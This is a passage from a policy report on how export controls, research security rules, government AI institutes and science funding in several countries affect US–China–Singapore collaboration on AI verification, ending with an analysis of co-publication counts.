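Britain has no single rule on research with China. A Chinese scientist is likely to first encounter the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which requires many foreign students and researchers to get a security clearance before they come to Britain to work on sensitive subjects, including AI. The Foreign Office decides each case based on the person and the proposed research. Chinese citizens are not exempt, unlike citizens of Singapore and the United States. In a 2022 speech, the head of MI5, the domestic security service, said that more than 50 students linked to the Chinese military had left after the government reformed the scheme. The scheme does not cover researchers who stay in China and take part online.

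Export licensing covers what a British university sends abroad. The control lists include chips, computers and encryption but have no category for AI itself. Officials consider the item, its destination and its likely use. Britain exempts technology in the public domain and "basic scientific research", which means work aimed at new knowledge of fundamental principles and not mainly at a practical goal. The research exemption is narrower than the US fundamental research exclusion. A verification tool has an obvious practical goal, so unpublished work on it could qualify for the US exclusion but not the British exemption. The difference only matters for technology on a control list, such as some encryption or the design of an advanced chip.

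The UK government can also intervene in transfers of intellectual property under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. In July 2022 it used the act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. An exclusive licence to a monitoring device might prompt a similar intervention, though an ordinary joint paper would not.

UK universities can get advice on research security from a government team. The UK government's *Research Collaboration Advice Team* (2026) reports that the team has 13 advisers and has dealt with more than 155 institutions and over 500 cases since March 2022. Export control is among the most common issues, and AI is among the main research topics. The advisers suggest safeguards and leave the decision to the university. In a 2025 survey, institutions rated their handling of research security as better than in 2023,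 which is encouraging, although these were self-assessments.

On 30 September 2026, MI5 publicly named a Chinese research funder, the China General Technology Research Institution, as a front for Chinese intelligence. More than 100 academics linked to Britain had worked on projects it funded, including some on AI. The security minister told academics to "end all arrangements" with it (Associated Press, *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute*, 2026). China rejected the accusation as "imaginary and purely fabricated" (Stan, *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’*, 2026).

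Unlike ordinary advice, the alert has a legal effect. Under the National Security Act 2023, a person who materially assists a foreign intelligence service commits an offence if they ought reasonably to know that their conduct could do so. Kernohan (2026), in *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration*, notes that anyone whose research the institution supports can now be expected to know about its links. Avoiding the institution may be difficult, because Britain has no national database of international collaborations and, according to Kernohan, the ultimate source of an overseas partner's money is very hard to trace. A British group in a verification project would have to ask its Chinese partner who pays for the work and judge whether the answer is reliable.

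### The British report of a chilling effect

Five days before the alert, Times Higher Education's *Tighter research security has 'chilling effect' on collaboration* (2026) covered a University of Manchester report in which academics criticised heightened security measures. The report found that these measures can discourage collaboration. The project's researchers planned to use publication data to identify British academics who work with foreign partners, then conduct a large survey of them and interview some in depth, according to the Manchester Institute of Innovation Research's *Building resilience in international research collaboration*.

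This design is better suited to finding out what academics know, fear and say they have changed than to measuring how much research has been lost. People who already have foreign partners may be more critical of security checks than their colleagues, and an academic who drops a Chinese partner may have several reasons for doing so. The finding is credible evidence that the effect exists, but it does not show how many projects were abandoned or how many of those involved AI.

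British MPs reached a similar view. Britain's research security system "lacks agility and speed", which leads cautious universities to give up potentially valuable collaborations, according to Times Higher Education's *UK response to research security threats ‘lacks agility and speed’* (2026). The MPs thought a better-resourced system would let universities build links with China without compromising national security. On this account, much of the damage comes from delay, because a university that waits three months to hear whether a project is acceptable may well choose a different partner, even if the answer would have been yes.

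Security specialists have the opposite complaint. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that university research is under "sustained and serious threat" and that the government's warnings are not getting through. It cites an earlier RUSI finding that academics have little incentive to consider national security. Both complaints could be right, since the academics who ask for advice are probably the careful ones, and delays discourage them more than careless colleagues who never ask.

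The government has promised a strategy to deal with this. A minister told Parliament in November 2025 that the strategy would present "a single, coordinated Government view" of research security for the first time, according to Parallel Parliament's *Research* (2025). The government abolished the department in charge of the strategy in July 2026, according to Research Plus' *Statement on HM Government Changes* (2026). Science now belongs to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to Salmon (2026) in *Chris McDonald sets out the government’s innovation priorities*. The strategy was still awaited in late September and appears to be unpublished in December 2026.

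### The European Union, Canada and Australia

In May 2024, the Council of the European Union adopted a non-binding recommendation on research security. The Council recommended that member states, research funders and universities assess the risk of each international project based on the topic, the partner organisation, the partner's country and their own weak points. The recommendation does not identify any country as hostile or list banned partners. It covers AI through the Commission's October 2023 list of critical technologies, which puts AI among the four areas with the most sensitive and immediate risks. A separate EU regulation sets binding export controls, and national authorities issue the licences. The regulation has the same narrow exemption for basic scientific research as the British rules.

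Most of the follow-up has gone into building expertise. *Research Security* (2025), by Science Europe, an association of research funders and research organisations, announced a task force, a support centre and a collection of cases and good practice. These should help a small university that has never assessed a Chinese partner, but a university in Munich could still approve a project that one in Delft rejects.

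The wording of such policies may also affect how researchers respond to them. The EU's motto is "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". The Swedish security policy institute ISDP (2026) argues that if officials describe openness and security as a trade-off, researchers come to see security only as a constraint on collaboration. It recommends presenting the two as mutually reinforcing. Better wording might reduce needless caution, but a researcher whose partner works for a military laboratory still faces a trade-off.

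Canada's policy is much closer to a ban. Since May 2024, the federal research funders have refused any grant application if the research aims to advance a technology on a list of sensitive areas and someone involved in the funded work is currently affiliated with, or supported by, an organisation on a second list. The sensitive areas include AI, cryptography and cybersecurity. The organisation list contains about 100 universities, institutes and laboratories in China, Iran and Russia with ties to the military or state security, including Beihang University.

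Because both conditions must hold, the funders could still support a project with Beihang on a subject outside the list of sensitive technologies, or one on AI with an unlisted Chinese university. Research that merely uses an existing sensitive technology is also allowed. Applicants could argue that a verification project uses machine learning only as test material, but they would have trouble claiming that it doesn't advance cybersecurity. The policy has no exception for safety research, and it applies only to grants from these funders.

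Canadian universities also have to keep track of US policy. In a July 2026 bulletin, the University of Regina (2026) told its researchers that NSF's ban would take effect on 1 October. The ban is still a proposal, but a Canadian partner that relied on the bulletin might already have changed its plans.

Australia extended its export law through the Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024, which made it an offence to supply controlled technology to certain foreign persons inside Australia without a permit. This offence closely resembles the US deemed export rule. The act also covers some onward transfers after the technology has left the country. It took effect in September 2024, and the new offences became enforceable six months later. Citizens of Britain, the United States and some other friendly countries are largely exempt, but Chinese citizens are not.

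The Australian control list covers computers, electronics and information security but has no heading for AI. After universities objected to the first draft, Parliament added an exemption for fundamental research, which means basic or applied work intended for publication and free of security restrictions on disclosure. Because the exemption includes applied work, research with a practical goal, such as building a verification tool, can qualify.

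The table compares these rules, along with Singapore's export law, as of 6 December 2026.

| Rule | Is AI named? | What is tested | Who decides | Automatic refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: technology catalogue | Yes, some kinds | Topic | Commerce and science authorities | Only for prohibited technology |
| China: travel approval for AI staff (press reports) | Reportedly | Person | Government agencies | No |
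| UK: academic clearance | Yes | Person and topic | Foreign Office | No |
| UK: export licence | No separate category | Topic, destination and use | Licensing officials | No |
| EU: 2024 recommendation | Yes, through a related list | Topic, partner and country | Universities, funders and member states | No, it is not binding |
| Canada: research funding policy | Yes | Topic and partner together | Federal research funders | Yes, if both conditions hold |
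| Australia: 2024 defence trade law | No separate category | Topic and person | Defence officials | No |
| Singapore: strategic goods law | No separate category | Topic and use | Singapore Customs | No |

The response to a proposed project with Beihang on checking training records would therefore vary by country. A Canadian funder would have to turn it down. A British university would get advice and make its own decision, probably a cautious one. A European university would assess the risk, and an Australian one would mainly check whether any of the technology was on the control list. Canada's rule is the easiest to apply but the worst at distinguishing harmless projects from dangerous ones. The European approach could distinguish them well if the assessors understand the technology.

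### Three partners, three sets of law

A joint project can do only what all its partners' laws allow. In the example project, Chinese export and secrecy law may stop the Chinese university from sharing a chipmaker's confidential documentation, and US law may stop the US university from doing the same. Each partner could have working software for its own chips but no right to explain fully how the software works. The partners could still exchange the training records and compare the results.

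A precaution under one country's law can also create a problem under another's. For example, the Chinese university might insist on a contract clause that lets a Chinese authority review the joint paper for state secrets and block its publication. If the US university accepted this restriction, it could arguably lose the fundamental research exclusion for the joint results until the review ended, and it might need a US licence to send some of them to China in the meantime.

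The partners can avoid this by having the Chinese university complete its review before it shares anything. The material it sends has then already passed review, and the joint results stay free of restrictions. This takes longer, and the Chinese university has to know early what the paper will contain.

More partners also mean more offices that can refuse a project. If three universities would each approve 90% of such projects and decided independently, all three would approve only about 73%. Real decisions are unlikely to be independent, since one university's refusal tends to alarm the others. The project must still wait for the slowest office, and a change in one country's rules can stop work that the other two countries still permit.

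### What a host in Singapore changes

Meeting in a neutral country avoids some entry problems. Researchers who meet in Singapore don't need a US visa or British clearance, and a Chinese scientist whom officials have warned against visiting the United States may still be free to attend. Xiao calls meetings in third countries essential for frank technical exchange. But the reported Chinese travel rule covers all overseas trips by the scientists it applies to, so they would need the same approval for a conference in Singapore as for one in San Francisco.

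Most of the other restrictions still apply when a project moves to another country. US export rules continue to cover US chips, and the conditions of a US grant apply wherever the researcher spends the money. Freshfields, another law firm, describes an approach to the Chinese investment regulation that traces where technology was developed and how it moved offshore. Under that approach, Chinese regulators would still treat Chinese verification software as Chinese if a Singaporean company were set up to hold it.

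Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act requires a permit to export listed goods and technology, including by electronic transmission, and can cover unlisted items meant for weapons of mass destruction. The list follows international ones, so the toy model's records should not need a permit, but some encryption and advanced computing technology might. Singapore's ministers have said that Singapore is not obliged to enforce other governments' unilateral export controls, though they expect companies to take those controls into account.

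Singapore can still prosecute people who deceive suppliers to evade those controls. In February 2025, prosecutors there charged three men with fraud under Singapore's own law, alleging that they had misled suppliers about who would use servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. A university could face the same kind of accusation if it told a chip supplier that only its own staff would use the machines and then gave a Chinese partner access, even if the access itself was lawful.

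Singapore is therefore more useful as a verifier than as a way around the rules. The Singaporean university can recompute the US and Chinese partners' records and report any differences without either partner having to let the other into its laboratories. Both partners still need to clear what they send, and the university has to check what it may pass on. If it forwards a file from one partner to the other, it may need to comply with the law of the country the file came from as well as Singapore's.

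## Government AI institutes and the politics of funding

Joint projects also need funding, and the most obvious public sponsors for research on checking AI systems are the institutes that governments have set up since 2023 to test advanced models. These institutes have changed their names several times, mostly to remove the word "safety". Some name changes came with a new mandate, while others made very little difference.

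### The US institute

The United States and Britain announced the first two institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The US AI Safety Institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that includes President Trump's preferred term for AI.

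The first change of name came with a new mandate. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave the centre six tasks. Some continued its earlier work, such as making voluntary agreements with developers and testing models for risks like cyberattacks and biological weapons. Others were about competition, including examining adversaries' AI systems for backdoors, opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and ensuring US dominance of international AI standards.

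The second change was almost entirely cosmetic. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks in nearly the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI". None of the tasks mentions checking compliance with an international agreement or doing research with foreign institutes. The centre could still develop verification methods as part of its work on measuring security, but a joint project with a Chinese university would not fit well with its listed tasks.

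The budget has stayed flat. The institute started with $10 million in March 2024, according to the wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*, and Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it. The bill would only set a ceiling, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

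Staffing has been less stable than the budget. The founding director resigned soon after the change of president in 2025. In April 2026 the government hired a new director and fired him within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

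Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think the connection could bring the centre more money and influence. The critics' concern matters more for verification, because a test result is less likely to reassure Beijing if the tester reports to the US president's staff.

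The same report found that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had started asking in August why it no longer reported on particular AI systems. However, on 24 November the centre asked for public comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. The draft is useful to other testers, but it does not replace results for particular models.

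The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argues that the government's current capacity is too small to address the most serious risks and proposes a much larger centre with its own high-security computing facilities. Those facilities could also support verification research, because testing a method on a leading developer's model requires a place where the weights can't leak.

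### The British institute

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also added a team on criminal misuse. The change narrowed the mandate, but the institute had worked on cyberattacks and weapons from the start.

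There is no sign that the new name reduced the British institute's funding. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives its founding resources as £50 million a year (about $68 million) and more than 100 full-time staff. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that the US centre's $10 million was about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. Exchange rates may explain part of the difference. On either figure, the British institute can afford research programmes that its American counterpart can't, even though the United States is home to leading AI developers.

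The British institute has also been more open to Chinese contacts. Singer and colleagues note that it has approached Chinese organisations. A British group that wanted to do the same would still have to satisfy the research security rules on partners and funding.

### The international network

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments agreed to link their institutes. The Wikipedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute* lists the parties as Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union. When the network held its first meeting in San Francisco that November, Kenya had joined, and Germany and Italy were no longer listed as separate members.

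According to China Focus, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science on 9 December 2025. The new name suits the members' joint work, which had mostly been comparing test methods. US support had already weakened. The United States was the network's first chair, but $3.8 million of the funding it promised was to come through the US Agency for International Development, which the Trump administration had largely dismantled by mid-2025.

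In the first joint test, in late 2024, the US, British and Singaporean institutes examined Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B, mainly to compare their methods. They measured its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts when answering from a given text. The institutes found that small differences in how each team set up a test could change the results.

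Singapore and Japan led a second exercise, in which members tested two open models in ten languages. Safeguards tended to work slightly less well in languages other than English, and humans still needed to check the work of the AI systems that graded the answers. In a third exercise, in 2025, members tested whether AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or could carry out cyberattacks. They focused on how to run such tests, because the methods were too new to compare models reliably.

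None of these evaluations checked a claim made by a distrusted party. But the first result still matters for verification, because if friendly institutes can get different scores from the same public model, a difference between American and Chinese results is weak evidence of cheating. Rivals would need to agree on the details of a test before they could conclude anything from a mismatch, just as the example project's partners must agree on how large a rounding difference to tolerate.

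China signed the declaration at Bletchley Park but is not in the network, partly because it had no national counterpart when the network formed and partly because it prefers to work through the United Nations. It has also proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization, although Concordia AI (2025), in *AI Safety in China #23*, found few details of the organization's structure or leadership. The United States would probably also be an obstacle to China joining the network today, because its centre's mandate treats Chinese AI mainly as a security threat.

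Joint work does not legally require membership in the network. According to Singer and colleagues, Singapore has already worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A Singaporean institute that belongs to the network and works with China could pass test methods between the two, if it had the right to share them.

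### China's counterpart

The China AI Safety and Development Association debuted publicly in February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, called it China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. Its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety", and Singer and colleagues suggest this may reflect different messages for domestic and foreign audiences.

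The association is a coalition of existing bodies. They include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two organisations under the industry ministry: CAICT, a research academy for information and communications technology, and the China Center for Information Industry Development. Tsinghua is the centre of the group, and the association's listed address and telephone number are there. Several prominent supporters work at Tsinghua, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who has warned publicly that AI could eliminate humanity.

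In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no separate staff, research teams or budget at the association. Fu wrote that it had government support, but it was unclear from which part of the government or in what form. Its main function was to represent China abroad. Member organisations, including CAICT and the two AI laboratories, test models themselves for politically unwelcome content and for dangers such as advice on making hazardous chemicals. The quality of those tests is sometimes hard to judge from outside.

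The association can serve as a contact point for foreign institutes. It can bring senior Chinese experts to a meeting, and its founding document calls for countries to exchange security research and technical tools. However, it could not have taken on part of a technical project in 2025, because it had no staff of its own to do the work. A foreign institute that wanted to test a verification method would have to make an agreement with one of the association's members.

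Those members differ widely in legal risk. The United States has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the Entity List, so NSF's proposed ban would cover it. The China Center for Information Industry Development has a branch that offers testing services to the military industry, which could worry a research security officer even if the center is not on any list. Tsinghua would be a much easier partner. A US grant holder would still need to know whether a project with the association counts as a project with its listed member.

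Independence is also a problem on the Chinese side. Li notes in China Focus that Western researchers have to ask whether a Chinese coauthor is giving an independent view or the state's. Repeatable tests reduce the problem because a partner who doubts a result can recompute it.

### What Congress enacted and what agencies spent

US university researchers depend much more on grants from NSF than on the AI centre, and Congress has largely protected NSF's budget. The White House asked for a 55% cut for fiscal 2026, but lawmakers agreed to reduce the agency's $9.06 billion by only 3.4%, according to Mervis's (2026) *Congress set to reject Trump's major budget cuts*. Most of that reduction had already happened, because the president had cancelled $234 million of the 2025 money, which was meant for large research facilities (Congressional Research Service, *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*).

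Zhang (2026) reported in *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts* that NIST received a slight budget increase. NIST's headline budget of $1.8 billion is misleading because it includes $662 million for construction and local projects that Congress added. Without them, the budget was about $1.2 billion, according to APS News' *NSF lags in grant awards and Trump again proposes deep cuts* (2026). The AI centre's $10 million is less than 1% of that.

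NSF had made far fewer awards by mid-September 2026 than a year earlier, according to Quinn (2026) in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*.

| National Science Foundation | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted by Congress | $9.06 billion | About $8.75 billion |
| Committed by mid-September | $8.1 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Grants awarded by mid-September | 8,600 | 6,200 |

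In each of the four years before 2025, the agency had awarded more than 10,000 grants by that point in the year. The Brennan Center reports that in 2025 the government cut or froze over $3 billion in grants that NSF and the National Institutes of Health had already approved, and that about $1.4 billion was still frozen or cancelled at the start of 2026.

One cause of the 2026 decline is that NSF withheld money. Wen (文, 2026), in *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少*, cites a *Nature* report that the agency had moved $1 billion into a central account that its core grant programmes could not use. By October, the New York Times reported that NSF had withheld $1.4 billion over the past year, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026).

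The number of new grants also fell because NSF used to pay for many grants in yearly instalments and now mostly pays the full amount at the start, so the same budget covers fewer new grants. The drop in the number of grants (28% in the table) therefore exaggerates the drop in funding (22%).

The agency also shifted funds between fields. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculates that NSF's research account was $7,176.5 million in both 2024 and 2026, but its six traditional research directorates lost $860 million, or 16%. Congress had said no directorate should lose more than 5%. According to Eos' *NSF cuts hundreds of science program budgets*, staff suspected the cuts were meant to free money for X-Labs, a $1.5 billion programme for independent research teams.

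AI is one of the subjects NSF favours. Much of the money in the central account was for a programme on major challenges that include AI, and the directorate for turning research into technology grew by 46%. Even in the social sciences, where NSF made only about 11% of its usual number of new grants, most were in AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making. A proposal on AI verification therefore benefits from its subject, but a small project, such as a toy-model experiment at one university, is at a disadvantage because NSF says it is now concentrating on larger and longer projects.

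Funding may also depend on which university applies. According to Scientific American's *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities*, NSF put an unusual hold on new funds for Duke, Harvard, Princeton and Yale. The four had together received 13 new grants in the fiscal year, compared with 218 in 2024. None of this required a rule about foreign partners or the proposed political review of every grant.

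The Pentagon's research budget grew by $4.9 billion, or 3%, in fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. The funder with the strictest bans on Chinese partners therefore gained money while NSF lost some. For fiscal 2027, the White House has proposed cutting NSF by 54% and NIST by 28%, but Congress has yet to settle either budget.

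### Foundations and British grants

Private foundations already pay for much of the contact between US and Chinese AI experts. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation fund the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, and China Focus names Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) among the other donors in this area. Most of these grants pay for meetings and policy research, which cost much less than building and testing hardware.

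Technical work has attracted some private money too. Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in 2025, though most of the topics concerned how models behave. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, has run a grant round worth a few million dollars at most for the kind of tamper-proof chip enclosure that Petrie and colleagues propose. Total philanthropic spending on verification is hard to estimate because funders usually count it as part of AI safety or AI governance.

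British public funding is larger but only partly relevant. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme, which aims for mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. This work is close to formal verification and could supply useful tools, but it does not address whether a rival has trained a forbidden model. In July 2025, the AI Security Institute and partners including Canada's AI safety institute started a £15 million fund for research on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend).

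British funders' conditions mostly concern where the work takes place. In 2024 the AI Security Institute launched an £8.5 million grant programme that required applicants to be based in Britain but encouraged them to work with researchers abroad. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency normally expects most of a project to happen in Britain but makes exceptions if the country would benefit. Under either approach, a British university could lead a verification project with a Singaporean partner. A Chinese partner might be acceptable in principle, but would probably have to bring its own funding.

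Foundations face fewer limits on whom they support, but under a Chinese law in force since 2017, a foreign non-profit must register an office in China or file its plans with the authorities through a Chinese partner before it funds activities there. In the example project, it would be simpler for a foundation to pay the US and Singaporean universities and for the Chinese university to pay its own researchers. This would also avoid some difficult questions about sending money across the border.

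A drawback of private funding is that it can leave government officials out of the research. Li points out that the most substantive US–China work on AI takes place where it has the least direct influence on policy. A verification method is useful only if governments eventually adopt it, and officials may take longer to trust one they had no part in developing.

### Whether money or law is the tighter limit

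The example project would cost $2.7 million if each university employed two researchers for three years at a full cost of $150,000 per person per year. The US share would be $900,000, about a ten-thousandth of NSF's annual budget. The United States can afford this, so the project depends on whether a funder is willing to pay for work with a Chinese partner.

The law currently allows the project with an unlisted partner such as Tsinghua, so funding is the tighter limit. The US group would be competing for a shrinking number of grants, and the AI centre has neither the budget nor the mandate to fund the project. The law matters more with a listed partner, because it rules out Pentagon money and makes relying on an NSF grant risky. The project would still be possible if a foundation paid for it.

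For larger experiments, the legal limit is tighter than the financial one, because more money does not remove it. Suppose the partners wanted a neutral data centre with 2,000 advanced chips. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $60 million, six times the annual budget of the US centre. A donor who covered the full amount would still need a US export licence to put the chips in a Singaporean university.

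This judgement is based on budgets and rules, because nobody has counted how many joint verification projects failed for lack of money and how many failed because lawyers blocked them. It could also change quickly if OMB finalises its grants rule. The US university would then probably depend on foundations for funding even with Tsinghua as the partner, and a larger NSF budget would not help it.

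## What counts of joint papers show

Papers with authors in both the United States and China are the most obvious evidence of whether scientists in the two countries still work together. The number of joint papers on AI was still increasing slightly in 2021. Joint work across a wider range of sensitive technologies peaked in 2019. Researchers disagree about how much of these trends is due to policy and how much to the growth of China's own science, partly because they count joint papers in different ways.

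### How researchers count joint papers

Counts of joint papers rely on databases that list each paper's authors and their employers. The choice of database matters for AI because many AI researchers publish at conferences or post preprints, which are drafts that no journal has reviewed yet. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (Wagner and Cai, 2022) used Web of Science, a commercial index, and left out preprints. *Cross-Border Tech Research Metrics*, a dataset from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, misses many Chinese-language papers. Most of those presumably have only Chinese authors, so leaving them out makes China's research look more international than it is.

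Researchers also have no agreed definition of an AI paper. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) counted about 497,000 papers from 41 conferences and 139 journals for the years 1990 to 2021. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) used the subject label in OpenAlex, a free database, and found about two million for the same years.

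Suppose the example project produces one paper with six authors, two from each university. Under full counting, which the Emerging Technology Observatory uses, the paper counts as one US–China paper, one US–Singapore paper and one China–Singapore paper. Under fractional counting, each pair of countries gets less credit when the paper also has authors from a third country. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, an analysis by the Australian security think tank ASPI, uses fractional counting so that a paper by one American and one Chinese scientist carries more weight than a paper by a large consortium.

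Another option is to count pairs of authors. The six authors form 15 pairs, and 12 of those cross a border. If the paper had five Chinese authors and one American, only five pairs would cross a border, but a simple count would still treat the paper as fully international. The share of cross-border pairs therefore falls when teams add members at home, even if they keep all their foreign partners.

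A scientist with posts in both the United States and China can produce a "joint" paper alone. Wagner and Cai found that authors with addresses in both countries appeared on a much smaller share of US–China papers in 2021 than in 2018. Some of the decline in joint papers may therefore come from people who gave up a second post, or stopped listing it, but kept working with the same colleagues. Web of Science also treats Hong Kong as separate from mainland China, so a paper by researchers in Shenzhen and neighbouring Hong Kong counts as international.

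Finally, the counts lag behind the research. Scientists may start a project years before its paper is published, and the paper then takes more time to appear in databases. Bucknall and colleagues, writing in April 2025, left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete.

### Why counts and shares can disagree

A coauthorship share is the percentage of one country's papers that have at least one author in a second country. Each pair of countries has two such shares, and they can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example.

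| | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| China's papers | 100 | 200 |
| US papers | 100 | 110 |
| Joint papers | 20 | 30 |
| Joint papers as a share of China's | 20% | 15% |
| Joint papers as a share of the US total | 20% | 27% |

Joint papers grew by 50%, which is slower than China's output and faster than that of the United States. They therefore fell as a share of China's papers and rose as a share of American papers.

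ASPI avoids choosing between the two countries by calculating a "collaboration intensity". It divides the joint papers by the geometric mean of the two countries' outputs, which is the square root of their product. In the example, the intensity is 20/√(100 × 100), or 0.20, in the first year and 30/√(200 × 110), also about 0.20, in the later year. On this measure nothing has changed. (ASPI applies the formula to fractional counts, but the principle is the same.)

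Zhou and colleagues found that the number of US–China AI papers rose steadily up to 2021. The share of US papers with a Chinese coauthor also rose, but the share of Chinese papers with a US coauthor has slipped since 2017.

A fall in the share of China's papers that are joint is therefore weak evidence that policy has reduced collaboration, while a fall in the same share for US papers is stronger evidence because it does not depend on China's total output.

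### AI safety papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory counts English-language papers on AI safety from 2019 to 2024. Authors at US organisations contributed to 11,829 of them, or 21% of the world total, and authors at Chinese organisations to 6,772, or 12%. Chinese papers increased by 365% over the period and US papers by 66%. Tsinghua University, the most convenient Chinese partner for the example project, contributed to 588 papers, more than any other organisation except Carnegie Mellon.

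The same page does not list how many of these papers the two countries wrote together, and such a count could easily mislead. If joint papers grew faster than US safety papers (66%) but slower than Chinese ones (365%), they became a larger share of US safety research and a smaller share of China's.

Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign coauthors for US researchers in AI safety, and kept that position through 2022. Most US papers on AI safety had no foreign coauthor. The United States began to tighten its rules just after China moved into first place, and China stayed there through the first four years of tighter rules. Joint work could still have declined, because China would stay in first place if every country's joint work with the United States fell together.

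These counts depend on a very broad definition of AI safety. For Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*, researchers trained a machine learning model to pick out anything close to AI safety, and it sometimes includes papers that don't belong. The model found about 45,000 papers from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research.

The estimates also change between releases. The earlier release attributed 30% of the 45,000 papers, or about 13,500, to US authors. The newer one attributes 11,829 to them, although its period starts and ends a year later and the field was growing quickly. US output is unlikely to have fallen, so the Observatory probably changed its data or labels, or more papers now lack information about where their authors work. Small changes in these figures are therefore weak evidence of real changes in research.

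The ranking of countries can change when papers are counted under a different label. *Whose fairness?* (2026), which covers research on bias in AI, found 29 papers by US and British authors, 17 by US and Canadian authors, 14 by US and German authors and 13 by US and Chinese authors. Those 13 were about 3% of the US papers in the sample and 22% of the Chinese ones. China ranks fourth among US partners in research on bias but first in AI safety, even though the two fields are close. So the totals for AI safety are a poor guide to any narrow part of it, including verification.

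### AI and machine learning as a whole

US and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, counted 9,660 such papers for 2021, about five times as many as for 2010. US and British researchers, the next most productive pair, wrote 3,560. Over the decade to early 2025, the US–China total passed 46,000, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025).

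Growth in joint AI papers had nearly stopped by the end of the Stanford data. The Emerging Technology Observatory found that they rose by about 3% from 2020 to 2021. A Japanese government report found that US–China papers across all fields fell by 5% in that year, while all international papers rose by 7%. Joint work therefore did better in AI than in other subjects, but it grew much more slowly than AI research as a whole.

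Data from leading conferences extend later, to mid-2024. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers about 107,000 papers from 13 leading conferences. In computer vision, 40% of the papers from 2020 to 2024 had authors in more than one country, the highest level since 2000. In machine learning, the international share fell sharply over the same period. US–China work made up about 12% of international collaborations at these conferences, but about 8% of those in machine learning.

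When Li and colleagues counted pairs of authors instead of papers, the international share fell in every subfield, in most cases from a peak between 2010 and 2014. They suggest that worsening relations between the United States and China are the main reason. But the average paper gained authors throughout this period, and larger domestic teams alone would lower the international share of pairs. The peak also came well before 2018.

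The fall in machine learning is harder to dismiss because it appears in both measures. However, Li and colleagues found papers through their DOIs, the permanent codes that publishers assign to articles, and the main machine learning conferences have published many papers without one, so the sample may be least reliable in the subfield with the largest drop. The count is worth repeating from the conferences' own records, since methods for checking training runs belong to this part of AI.

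Gallo and colleagues tested whether the United States and China work together as much as their size would predict. They compared the real network of joint papers with random networks in which each country had, on average, the same number of partners and the same total of joint papers. The two countries wrote fewer AI papers together than in the random networks, and the gap has widened since the 2000s. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026), which is not limited to AI, also found that the two countries had little preference for working together, and that this preference has weakened since 2015. By these measures, collaboration between them was weakening years before the restrictions, even as the number of joint papers rose.

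### A political break or China's own growth

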